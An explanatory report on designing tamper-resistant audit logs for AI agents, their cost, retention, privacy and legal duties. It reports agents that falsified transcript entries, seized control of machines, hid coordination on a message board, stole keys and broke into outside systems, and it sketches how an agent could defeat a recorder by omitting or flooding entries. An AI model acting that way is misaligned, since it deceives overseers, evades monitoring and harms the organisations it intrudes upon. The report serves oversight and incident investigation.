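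The first explanation is less certain because METR guesses that a grader checking for cheating would have used the same transcripts METR had, though no grader did this check. OpenAI does not specify which logs it means, and METR published its report without having seen OpenAI's, so the two reports do not settle the question. OpenAI could settle it by comparing some of the 96 transcripts with the logs its monitors received.

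### Recording outside the agent's reach

A model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness write each entry and send it to a store that the agent cannot modify. The harness must also label where each piece of text came from. In a study they cite, one planted line with a false origin caused a simple check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it prevented this.

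Their design assumes that the harness itself is secure. But in July, some agents gained full control of the virtual machine containing their test environment, so they could have tampered with a recorder inside it. Records would be harder to falsify if the recorder ran on a separate machine, especially if it observed what programs do instead of relying on the results they return.

The stored records need the same protection. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had copied each message to another system as it arrived, the investigators could have checked the board against those copies.

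If the harness signs its entries, the signing key also belongs on a machine the agent cannot reach, because anyone who steals it can sign false entries. The theft of the package server's key in July shows that the risk is realistic.

### Making gaps visible

The harness can number its entries before it sends them to the store. If the store receives entries 57 and 59, a reviewer can see that 58 is missing. The hash chain alone might not reveal this, because a store that computes the chain from what it receives would link 59 directly to 57.

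Numbering the entries doesn't make it possible to detect a loss at the end of a run. METR believes that an unknown share of its transcripts broke off early. A closing entry that gives the total number of entries would let an investigator tell a finished run from one whose ending is missing.

To cover runs that never close properly, the harness can send a signal at regular intervals, perhaps every ten seconds, with the number of its latest entry. If the signals stop, the operator knows roughly when recording failed, but not whether the cause was a crash, a broken connection or interference. One of the agents in July built something similar, a background program that sent regular messages to the board so that others could tell when its machine had been reset because the messages would stop. METR's impression is that this worked.

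An agent that controls the recorder could omit an action and keep the numbers and signals regular. It could also act through an unlogged channel or flood the recorder with so many events that some entries are lost, two problems that Shah and Kathrotia list as unsolved. A harness could hold each tool call until the store confirms that it has saved the previous entry, but then a fault in the store would also stop the agent. A laboratory running a cybersecurity test might accept that more readily than a travel company taking bookings.

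### Comparing independent records

To find false entries, and actions that the harness never logged, an investigator needs another record of the same events. For Ana's €341 ticket, there could be four:

| Record | What it should contain | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Payment call, amount, result | The vendor, or an agent that controls the machine |
| Operating system | Which program ran, when and for how long | The same, unless the monitor is outside the agent's machine |
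| Network gateway | Connection to the card processor, time, amount of data | Whoever controls the gateway |
| Card processor | Charge, amount, time | The card processor |

If the harness recorded one payment and the card processor recorded two, the harness's log is probably incomplete. If the harness recorded a successful fare search but the gateway recorded no connection to the fare website, the result may be false, or the harness may have used a saved copy of an earlier search. A mismatch therefore shows an investigator where to look, but not which record is wrong.

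Matching records are strong evidence only if they were hard to falsify together. If the operating system's monitor sends its data through the harness, or one administrator password opens all the vendor's logs, a single intruder could make the records match. Bills are a useful check because another company produces them. If the model provider charges for 14 calls and the vendor's log has 13, one call is probably missing from the log.

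This approach might have exposed the falsified entries in July. In some cases, the command in the transcript had never run, so an independent record of the programs run on the machine should have differed from the transcript. After the incident, OpenAI began introducing common monitoring of accounts, network traffic and the systems that manage its machines, along with more sensors on the machines themselves. It warns that companies should expect models to attack such controls too. These records can help OpenAI check its agents, but OpenAI controls all the records, so outsiders still have to trust the company.

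### When the operator has something to hide

An operator may want to delete records that would embarrass it or help someone sue it, or it may have better reasons, such as protecting customers or trade secrets. Some evidence also disappears during repairs. Responders at OpenAI reimaged compromised machines, replacing the software on them with a clean copy. Reimaging a machine without first saving the old disk may destroy logs that investigators need.

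If an outsider already holds the newest hash, the operator cannot secretly alter or delete an entry in the chain. A hash can also prevent the operator from handing over only convenient runs. If the operator gives the outsider a daily hash covering all its runs, it must account for every run to reproduce that hash when investigators later ask for the day's records. Without such a check, investigators depend largely on the operator's word. OpenAI assured METR that its transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction, but METR had no direct access to the systems that held the originals.

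Redaction also makes a published report harder to trust, because readers can't compare it with the original. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to 30 verbatim excerpts, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where its report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, which is useful to know because METR had seen the material. But METR also says that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that companies would be discouraged from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings.

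A decision not to collect something is harder to detect, since there may be nothing to hash. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the logging settings and retention policy in the audit trail. If the vendor stopped storing reasoning text on 3 June, an entry could show who approved the change and why, so investigators would not mistake the missing text for a technical fault. If the vendor had never stored it, the trail would show that this was the policy. But somebody who secretly disables logging could also omit the entry, and then only records held elsewhere might reveal the missing activity.

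### What published designs have demonstrated

The library by Ojewale and colleagues recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. They write that this check can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the trail. That claim is too strong for the version they built, which cannot detect a shortened or fully recomputed chain because no outside party holds a copy of any hash. Their wider design allows for outside timestamps and signatures, which would address much of this weakness.

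Bindschaedler and colleagues included the outside record and tested their system on artificial workloads. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, as well as attempts to maintain two versions of the chain. This is good evidence that the method protects the integrity of entries once they are in the log, but it does not show that the system would detect a false result before it is logged.

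Shah and Kathrotia's test with planted faults comes closer to checking whether records are true, because the faults included reused approvals and text with a forged origin. But it was a controlled test rather than one in a working product, and it left out attackers who control the harness and operators who can rewrite the store. A harder test would give an agent control of the machine its harness runs on, let it falsify some results, and measure how many of the falsified results investigators could find from records kept elsewhere.

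## What does recording cost, and whose privacy does it touch?

Keeping a second copy of every record where the agent cannot reach it makes falsification easier to detect. But the vendor has to pay for that copy, and somebody could steal Ana's travel plans, and perhaps her password, from it.

### What a million runs would cost

Recording has four costs: capturing the data, storing it, having software read it, and having people review what the software flags. Suppose Ana's vendor budgets for a million runs, or 100 days at 10,000 runs a day. Each run contains 20,000 tokens of text, at four bytes per token. Storage costs $0.025 per gigabyte per month, and having a model read the text costs $1 to $5 per million tokens, depending on the model's size. A reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each flagged run. These figures are all assumptions, and a real vendor would substitute its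 own volumes and its providers' current prices.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 200 hours of engineering at $60 | $12,000, once |
| Storage | 1 million runs × 20,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 80 GB | $2 a month |
| Automated reading | 20 billion tokens, each read once | $20,000 to $100,000 |
| Human review | 1,050 flagged runs × 10 minutes = 175 hours | $10,500 |

Automated reading costs the most, and storage costs almost nothing. The ratio between the two costs doesn't depend on the number or length of runs. A million tokens take up 4 megabytes, which cost $0.0001 a month to store and at least $1 to read, so one reading costs at least as much as 10,000 months of storage. Even if a searchable log service charged a hundred times as much for storage, one reading would cost as much as about eight years of it. Screenshots take more space, but storing them is still inexpensive.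 If a browser agent saves 20 screenshots of 500 kilobytes per run, the million runs fill 10 terabytes, which cost $250 a month to store.

With the cheaper model, automated reading costs 2 cents per run and human review costs $10, so human review becomes the larger expense once the software flags more than one run in 500. OpenAI's monitor for its staff's coding agents seems to have flagged runs at a far lower rate. According to IT Brief UK, it covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests.

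Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if a bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, retaining and processing the data would become impractically expensive, so they advise companies to record less. The figures above support their concern about processing but not about retention. A vendor could store everything and decide later what to read, which is a better way to detect unfamiliar behaviour. Privacy is a better reason than cost to record less.

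The harness wastes storage if it saves the complete input at every model call, because each input repeats the conversation so far. The inputs in Ana's five-step booking came to 17,400 tokens, but only about 5,300 were new. In a run of 100 equal steps, the harness would store each piece of text about 50 times on average. It can instead store each piece once and list which pieces went into each input. That list also preserves evidence of what a summary left out.

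The same repetition makes a long run much cheaper to read than to produce. Over those 100 steps, the agent's model processes about 50 times as much input as a monitor that reads the finished transcript once. At equal prices, and ignoring output, the monitor adds about 2% to the bill. If the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for repeated text, the monitor adds about 17%.

Vendors can reduce this cost further by reading in two stages. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. A light check covers all traffic, and the expensive analysis covers only what the light check flags. Suppose the vendor's light check costs $0.05 per million tokens and sends 2% of runs to the $5 model. The total is then $3,000 instead of $100,000. But the $5 model reads only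 the flagged runs, and a light check built to recognise known problems would probably miss a false student claim.

Investigating an incident seems to cost far more per run than screening. METR used roughly $400,000 in API credits on about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts' lengths are not public, but if they averaged five million tokens, reading them all once at $5 per million tokens would have cost about $32,500. METR's agents did much more than read them once, often working in large nested groups and searching for patterns. The $400,000 also leaves out the investigators' own time. OpenAI let METR send requests at an unusually high rate, so an outsider with the same money and a normal account might have needed much longer.

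### What is left when somebody notices late

If a provider deletes text after 30 days, nobody can use it to explain an episode discovered after two months. A 30-day limit would have damaged the investigations of summer 2026, since OpenAI took more than two months to understand its agents' message board and Anthropic took even longer to find its earliest intrusion. These companies could look back because the runs were their own, but providers promise to delete the text of customers' runs much sooner.

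The following retention periods come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and the terms OpenAI and Google publish for their business platforms. Google last updated its Gemini API page in April 2026, and the other terms are those in force in November.

| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged content | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
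| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | With approval, for some functions |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | By agreement, with limits for the strongest models |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | Not mentioned |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No routine abuse log | Prompts up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging |
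| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and several OpenAI models | Up to 30 days | No separate period | If the model's provider approves |

Keeping flagged content for longer does little to preserve records of behaviour that no classifier recognises. Anthropic keeps classifier scores for seven years, up to five years longer than the text they describe. In 2031 an analyst could still count how often a classifier flagged content in 2026, but could not read that content.

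Thirty days is also short compared with the time between models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models that need extra safeguards and the date each was added: Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which are gaps of 83 and 70 days. By the time a new version arrives, the ordinary text from its predecessor's first weeks has been deleted, so nobody can compare how the two behaved when customers first used them unless somebody kept a sample.

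Customers can keep their own copies, but they have to arrange this in advance. OpenAI keeps the logs on its compliance platform for 30 days and tells companies that want to keep them longer to download them continuously. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, developers can delete their Gemini logs after 7, 14, 28 or 55 days, or move selected logs to a dataset with no set time limit. A developer would have to know which logs matter before they are deleted.

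Under a zero-retention contract, the provider deletes a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, but other records of the run can remain. OpenAI's interface for hosted agents is not eligible for zero retention and stores each agent's data until the customer deletes them. If an agent calls a tool server run by another company, that company's terms apply to whatever it receives. Ana's vendor may also keep a complete record while its provider keeps nothing. The vendor can use that record to investigate its own agent, but the provider has no text to check whether the same model behaves oddly for other customers.

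### Metadata or full text?

There is a strong case for keeping only metadata. Customers give models health data, financial records and unpublished research. An agent with access to a customer's mailbox may also copy into its input a message about an illness from a colleague who never agreed to this. A thief who breaks into a central store of such text gets the secrets of thousands of companies. If a provider keeps only metadata, it has no such text to lose or to hand to a government.

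Chan and colleagues add that if agents take over many human activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. They think agents may be easier to monitor than people, because so much of their activity passes through a few companies. Governments or those companies could abuse this for surveillance.

Data protection law supports the demand for restraint. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's logs may count as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for instance when the agent can open files about identifiable people. GDPR requires an organisation to have a specific purpose for handling such data, collect only what that purpose requires, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. "Finding behaviour that nobody has thought of" is an awkward purpose to state, because it sets no obvious limit on what to collect. Keeping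 only metadata does not avoid the law, because a log line under a pseudonym is still personal data if the vendor can link it to Ana. A line showing that her agent contacted a cancer clinic also reveals a good deal about her.

Supporters of recording full text argue that the most serious problems show up only when someone compares many interactions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Each attempt may look like a harmless failure. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues for better privacy but concedes that some risks show up only across interactions. One of its examples is an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop. Metadata would show a user message followed by more tool calls, as it would for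 an ordinary conversation.

Anthropic acted on this argument in June 2026, when it began requiring 30 days' retention for its strongest models, even from customers with zero-retention contracts. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success". It probably would not have taken those risks for a safeguard it thought useless. Yet by the autumn Anthropic was offering eligible customers zero retention on the same models while it built an alternative. It may have judged a temporary gap in its records acceptable, or it may have been losing too many customers.

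Recording full text seems better for detecting new behaviour, because metadata may not show whether an action had permission, as in Ana's booking. But somebody other than the provider can keep the text, and both companies are now moving towards that arrangement.

### Leaving the text with the customer

Under OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, the customer holds the text on its own systems or encrypts it with its own keys, and software searches related interactions for signs of misuse. OpenAI's staff receive only the type of activity and its severity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which the alerts go to the customer and no one at Anthropic has to read anything.

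This is much better for investigators than immediate deletion, since the text still exists and the customer can choose to share it. It also moves costs to the customer, who pays the cloud company for storage and for each time the software reads the data. The customer must also provide staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

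The arrangement would hide behaviour that fits no category on the provider's list. Anthropic's system looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials and other serious misuse, so a false student claim would probably raise no alert. The arrangement would also hide weak patterns spread over many customers. If a new model misuses a saved password once at each of 50 companies, each company may dismiss the one strange run it sees, and the provider won't see any of the runs, which it could otherwise have viewed together.

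OpenAI's zero-retention promise also has exceptions. OpenAI may tell a customer in advance that a model is no longer eligible, and then keep the text encrypted, without human review. It may also keep flagged text for its staff to read if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### What the other compromises would hide

A provider can also keep the text but restrict who can read it. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains for its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers may open them in specified circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. These restrictions delay the discovery of anything that does not meet the conditions for access. The provider could also allow access to investigate behaviour that staff cannot explain, and require a second person's approval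 so that no one can open a conversation out of curiosity alone.

Redaction removes names, passwords and similar details before storage, but it can also hide their misuse. If the harness replaces every password with the word "password", a reviewer cannot see that one user's agent logged in with someone else's. The harness can avoid this by replacing each password with a code computed with a secret key. The same password then always gets the same code, so the reviewer can follow it from one step to the next without learning the password. A redaction program might also mistake a coded message between agents for an access key and delete it. It will also miss some personal details. If each of a million runs contains three and the program overlooks 1% of them, 30,000 remain in the store.

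Sampling protects most users completely, since nobody keeps their text. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend it and cite network monitoring, where engineers may log one packet in 1,000. But an agent's steps depend on one another, so the vendor should sample whole runs rather than individual steps. Sampling 10% of runs gives it a 10% chance of keeping all five steps of Ana's booking, compared with one in 100,000 if it samples each step independently at the same rate.

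Even whole runs may be too small a unit to sample. If an agent writes a note during one run in March and acts on it during another in April, a 10% sample of runs has only a 1% chance of including both, so the vendor should sample 10% of users instead and keep all their runs. This would still miss most rare behaviour. It would also miss most cooperation between agents that work for different users, because the sample would include both users only 1% of the time.

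Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend fuller records where more is at stake, such as for an agent that checks loan applications rather than one that summarises meeting notes. This limits intrusion well, but it misses new abilities that first appear in tasks that look harmless beforehand. The agent that broke into Medicare's portal was researching medical spending, and one of the first OpenAI agents to try to reach the internet through the package server had a spreadsheet task.

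Under Google Cloud's usual terms for its own models, Google may log prompts only if its classifiers detect suspicious activity. Recording only after such a trigger misses behaviour that the classifiers do not recognise, and any cases from before the first alert.

Summaries over many users reveal the least about each person. Chan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to a published count so that one person's presence makes very little difference to it. Smaller values of its parameter, ε, give stronger protection. If each person contributes at most one run to a count, the standard deviation of the usual noise is √2/ε, or about 14 runs at a strict setting of ε = 0.1. A rise in hidden-city tickets from 20 to 400 in 10,000 bookings would still be obvious, but six intrusions in 141,006 runs would be too few to distinguish from the noise. Even with accurate counts,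 analysts can see changes only in what they have already chosen to count.

### Records of tests and training

Most of these objections are weaker for a developer's own training and evaluation runs, which rarely contain customers' text. Money is more of a constraint for these runs. At the prices assumed above, having a model read 50,000 evaluation runs of five million tokens each once would cost $250,000 to $1.25 million. That is a large sum, but probably a small fraction of the cost of producing the runs.

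These records raise privacy concerns when an agent leaves its test environment. The agents at OpenAI used other people's leaked credentials and retrieved data from Hugging Face and Medicare, so the transcripts may contain outsiders' information. Staff who give internal agents access to their mail or files also have an interest in who reads the transcripts of those runs. A developer can keep the full text of an ordinary test for years with little harm, but it should restrict access to transcripts containing outsiders' data and remove those data once investigators no longer need them.

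## Who must keep such records, and who may see them?

Ana's vendor can largely decide what to log and how long to keep it, within the limits of data protection law and its contracts. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logging, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists the main high-risk areas, which include employment, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not flight booking.

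If the vendor also sold an agent that screens job applicants, that agent would probably be high-risk. The vendor would be its provider (the company that puts the system on the market), and an employer who used it would be a deployer.

| Rule | Who it binds | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
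| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitoring after sale, incident reports | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluations, incident reports | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Incident reports | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Incident reports | 1 January 2027 |

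### What a high-risk system must log

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and oversee its daily operation. For most systems, the article does not specify which fields to record. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes guidance on the EU AI Act, says companies should work out what to record from their risk assessment and the system's purpose. Two vendors of hiring agents could therefore keep quite different logs and both comply.

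The exception is remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. Its logs must contain at least four things:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Suppose the police use such a system at a railway station from 14:00 to 18:00. The required record includes the faces it matched, but not the faces it missed or the software version. If an update made the system miss twice as many suspects, the log would show fewer matches, but an analyst could not tell whether the software had become worse or fewer suspects had passed the camera.

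The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Six months would have been long enough for the investigations of summer 2026, in which the longest detection lag was about 16 weeks.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. An employer that rents a hiring agent might hold a list of its decisions, while the provider holds the prompts and tool calls. Each must keep its own records, but neither article requires a common identifier that would let an investigator match them. The six-month minimum also does not specify whether logs must contain full text, so a company could keep metadata for six months and delete the text after 30 days if its risk assessment supported that choice.

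### Monitoring after sale, and reporting harm

Article 12 requires a system to produce logs, and the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Providers must check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers, who must also monitor the system themselves. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

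The EU originally planned a compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is to let companies fit monitoring to their own organisation. This seems sensible for small companies, but it will make records harder to compare across providers.

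The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident the system causes within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

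These rules would not have covered OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, but if they had, OpenAI would have had to report it sooner. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. A 15-day limit counted from that date would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the agency. OpenAI waited because it wanted to give a detailed account, and permission to report in stages largely removes that reason for delay.

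The deadlines start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident. A provider that never reads its logs may therefore have nothing to report for months, although it would be breaching its duty to monitor. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so it leaves out near misses like those in the British AI Security Institute's exercise, where a software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code. The threshold is debatable even for harmful incidents. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's vagueness about what makes an incident serious, a judgement that decides whether the reporting process starts.

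### Why the logging rules are late

The logging rules were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amending law postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Union says the delay was needed mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

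White & Case point out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so their duties to monitor and report have formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed part of Chapter III includes the rules that define which systems are high-risk and the requirements against which providers must check their systems, so Articles 72 and 73 probably have nothing to apply to before December 2027.

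Even then, older systems will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that puts its hiring agent on the market in November 2027 could keep selling the same version without the required logs. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The vendor therefore has a reason to describe any later update as minor, and without logs an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

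### Frontier models and the gap before release

A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, which customers can use for many tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and have been in force since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against theft and attack. They must also "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents without undue delay, according to activeMind.legal's copy of the text. Article 55 doesn't mention logs, although a developer can hardly document an incident without them.

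A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) stresses that they may comply in another way. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers that sign the code must send the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a report on each model's characteristics and risks before placing it on the market. They must also report incidents by fixed deadlines. The code also calls for them to monitor models after release for signs that a risk has become unacceptable.

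The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission has published a form for these incident reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies somewhat less afraid to report, though a report could still lead investigators to embarrassing evidence.

These rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never did this with the research model behind most of July's attack. The code has the same limitation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code's risk process applies to major deployment decisions, such as a release in the EU or a significant update.

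Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says one could argue for a broader reading, in which the Act applies once a company releases a system internally or once somebody uses an internal system's outputs in the EU. But it also notes that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and it considers the position of general-purpose models uncertain.

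The broader reading fits some internal uses better than others. If a developer's staff use an unreleased agent every day to write the company's software, that looks much like putting a system into service. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an evaluation, and those that first used OpenAI's package server as a message board were in training, which Article 2(8) seems to exclude. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, Article 55 might require OpenAI to report that model's part in the attack but not the research model's.

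The gap can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

### American laws and a voluntary accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from that use. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

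Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer can be a reportable incident even if nobody is injured. The model must have used deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. To recognise such a case, a developer would need records of what the model did, and probably of its reasoning, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to log their agents' actions. Its retention rule instead requires a developer that removes sensitive passages from a published safety document to keep the full version for five years.

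New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. A short deadline helps an agency that could still fix a vulnerable server, but it does not shorten the weeks before the developer looks at its records. Those weeks made up most of the delay at Anthropic.

State prosecutors can also demand records after an incident. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face attack, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. These demands can cover internal models regardless of the AI Act, but they can only preserve records that still exist.

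In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so nobody could enforce any promise in it to keep records or show them to an auditor.

### Standards and official guidance

Technical standards could provide more detailed instructions. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have worked on one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Companies may follow such a standard voluntarily, or a customer may require it by contract. Under the AI Act, however, a provider is legally presumed to comply only if it follows harmonised European standards, and the delay in preparing those is one reason the dates were postponed. NIST, the US standards institute, has published an advisory report on the challenges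 of monitoring deployed AI, but it does not require logging.

The Australian Government has issued more specific guidance on agents, as an addendum to its technical standard for AI in public agencies. Agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their surroundings. The addendum lists what this may include:

- goal drift and unexpected behaviour patterns
- the order of an agent's actions, and its exchanges with other agents
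- errors from failed tool calls
- changes to memory, permissions and the environment

These examples cover much of what an investigator would want to know, including several things that Article 12 leaves open. But only the general duty to monitor is compulsory. Audit trails are listed among the possible features of a central "control tower" that agencies "should" set up. The addendum also covers only AI agents that agencies use themselves, so it would not have helped Services Australia notice an American company's agent breaking into the Medicare portal.

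### What outside investigators may see

A duty to keep records doesn't give anyone else the right to read them. EU data protection law lets Ana ask her vendor for the personal data it holds about her, but doesn't entitle her to the vendor's internal tests or other customers' runs. If an equality body suspects a hiring agent of discrimination, it can ask the national authority that supervises AI products, which can obtain the records from the provider or the deployer.

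The European Union's AI Office gained stronger powers in July 2026. They cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office can demand access and explanations, enter premises, copy records and question staff. It can also order a company to retain data and appoint independent experts to help. A company that refuses to cooperate may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

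An order to retain data would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was reinstalling compromised machines. But such an order cannot recover text that a company has already deleted under a 30-day policy. The AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act. If Article 2(8) excludes an internal research model, these powers probably do not cover that model's records.

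METR and Redwood Research carried out the most detailed outside investigation of 2026 at OpenAI's invitation and within a scope that OpenAI set. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

METR has since described what a full investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to:

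- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data, for instance to count similar incidents during training

For an even deeper investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and observing how the resulting model behaves, which would directly test whether those data caused a behavior. For example, OpenAI reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If a model trained without those episodes still exploited its environment, the rewards would not fully explain the behavior. This experiment requires at least partly retraining a model, so only the developer or somebody with similar resources could run it.

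The first request matters most for distinguishing a capability from a tendency. Transcripts show that the agents broke into Hugging Face under certain conditions, but not how often the same model would do so with a different task or whether an earlier version could have done it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could come first, to give the public and others the basic facts sooner.

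### The comparison with air accidents

Some critics of the OpenAI investigation want a neutral body with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. They point out that OpenAI chose the questions, could redact the report, paid for the computing and could decline to invite the investigators again. An investigator who depends on a company in this way may soften a finding without being asked, and METR's account of how it drafted its report gives this concern some support. The critics suggest the law should require companies to submit to an investigation when an incident exceeds a fixed level of severity.

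The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. This would let anyone check a company's account. But the traces from July also contain working attack methods, stolen credentials and data from other organisations, so full publication could cause further harm.

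Companies have reasons to restrict access. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote, because reasoning text may reveal how a company trains its models. Security is a plausible reason for restricting access to a model that has broken into other companies' systems. Privacy is a strong reason not to circulate transcripts that contain strangers' data.

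These arguments are stronger against publication than against confidential access. American air-accident investigators may listen to an entire cockpit voice recording, but the law bars them from releasing it. They publish the parts of a transcript relevant to the accident. Airlines and manufacturers contribute technical knowledge, while the safety board writes the conclusions. An AI investigator could likewise work on the company's premises, read all the records, run a dangerous model on an isolated machine, remove passwords and personal data, and decide what the report says.

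The comparison is imperfect because an air crash is usually obvious, whereas OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A rule triggered by severity still depends on somebody noticing the incident. Aircraft investigators also don't normally need the manufacturer's newest product to read the evidence, whereas METR relied on OpenAI's models and computing. A public investigator would need its own budget for models and computing, preferably with models from more than one company.

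### Finding new capabilities, or only assigning responsibility?

Most of these duties concern past harm or compliance with known requirements. Article 12 comes closest to requiring the discovery of new capabilities, because its logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications. VDE, a German engineering association, reads this as covering "emerging risks". Suppose the hiring agent starts searching applicants' social media and ranking women lower if they seem pregnant. The provider should find this, since it threatens a fundamental right. If the agent instead works out how to phone applicants' former employers, the provider may have no duty to notice, although the same ability could later help the agent deceive somebody.

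The term "substantial modification" doesn't fill this gap. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the definition, which requires a change to the system after it reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. If an agent writes its own program to place a phone call, the new ability probably falls outside this definition, because the vendor has not changed the system as it would have by adding a telephone tool.

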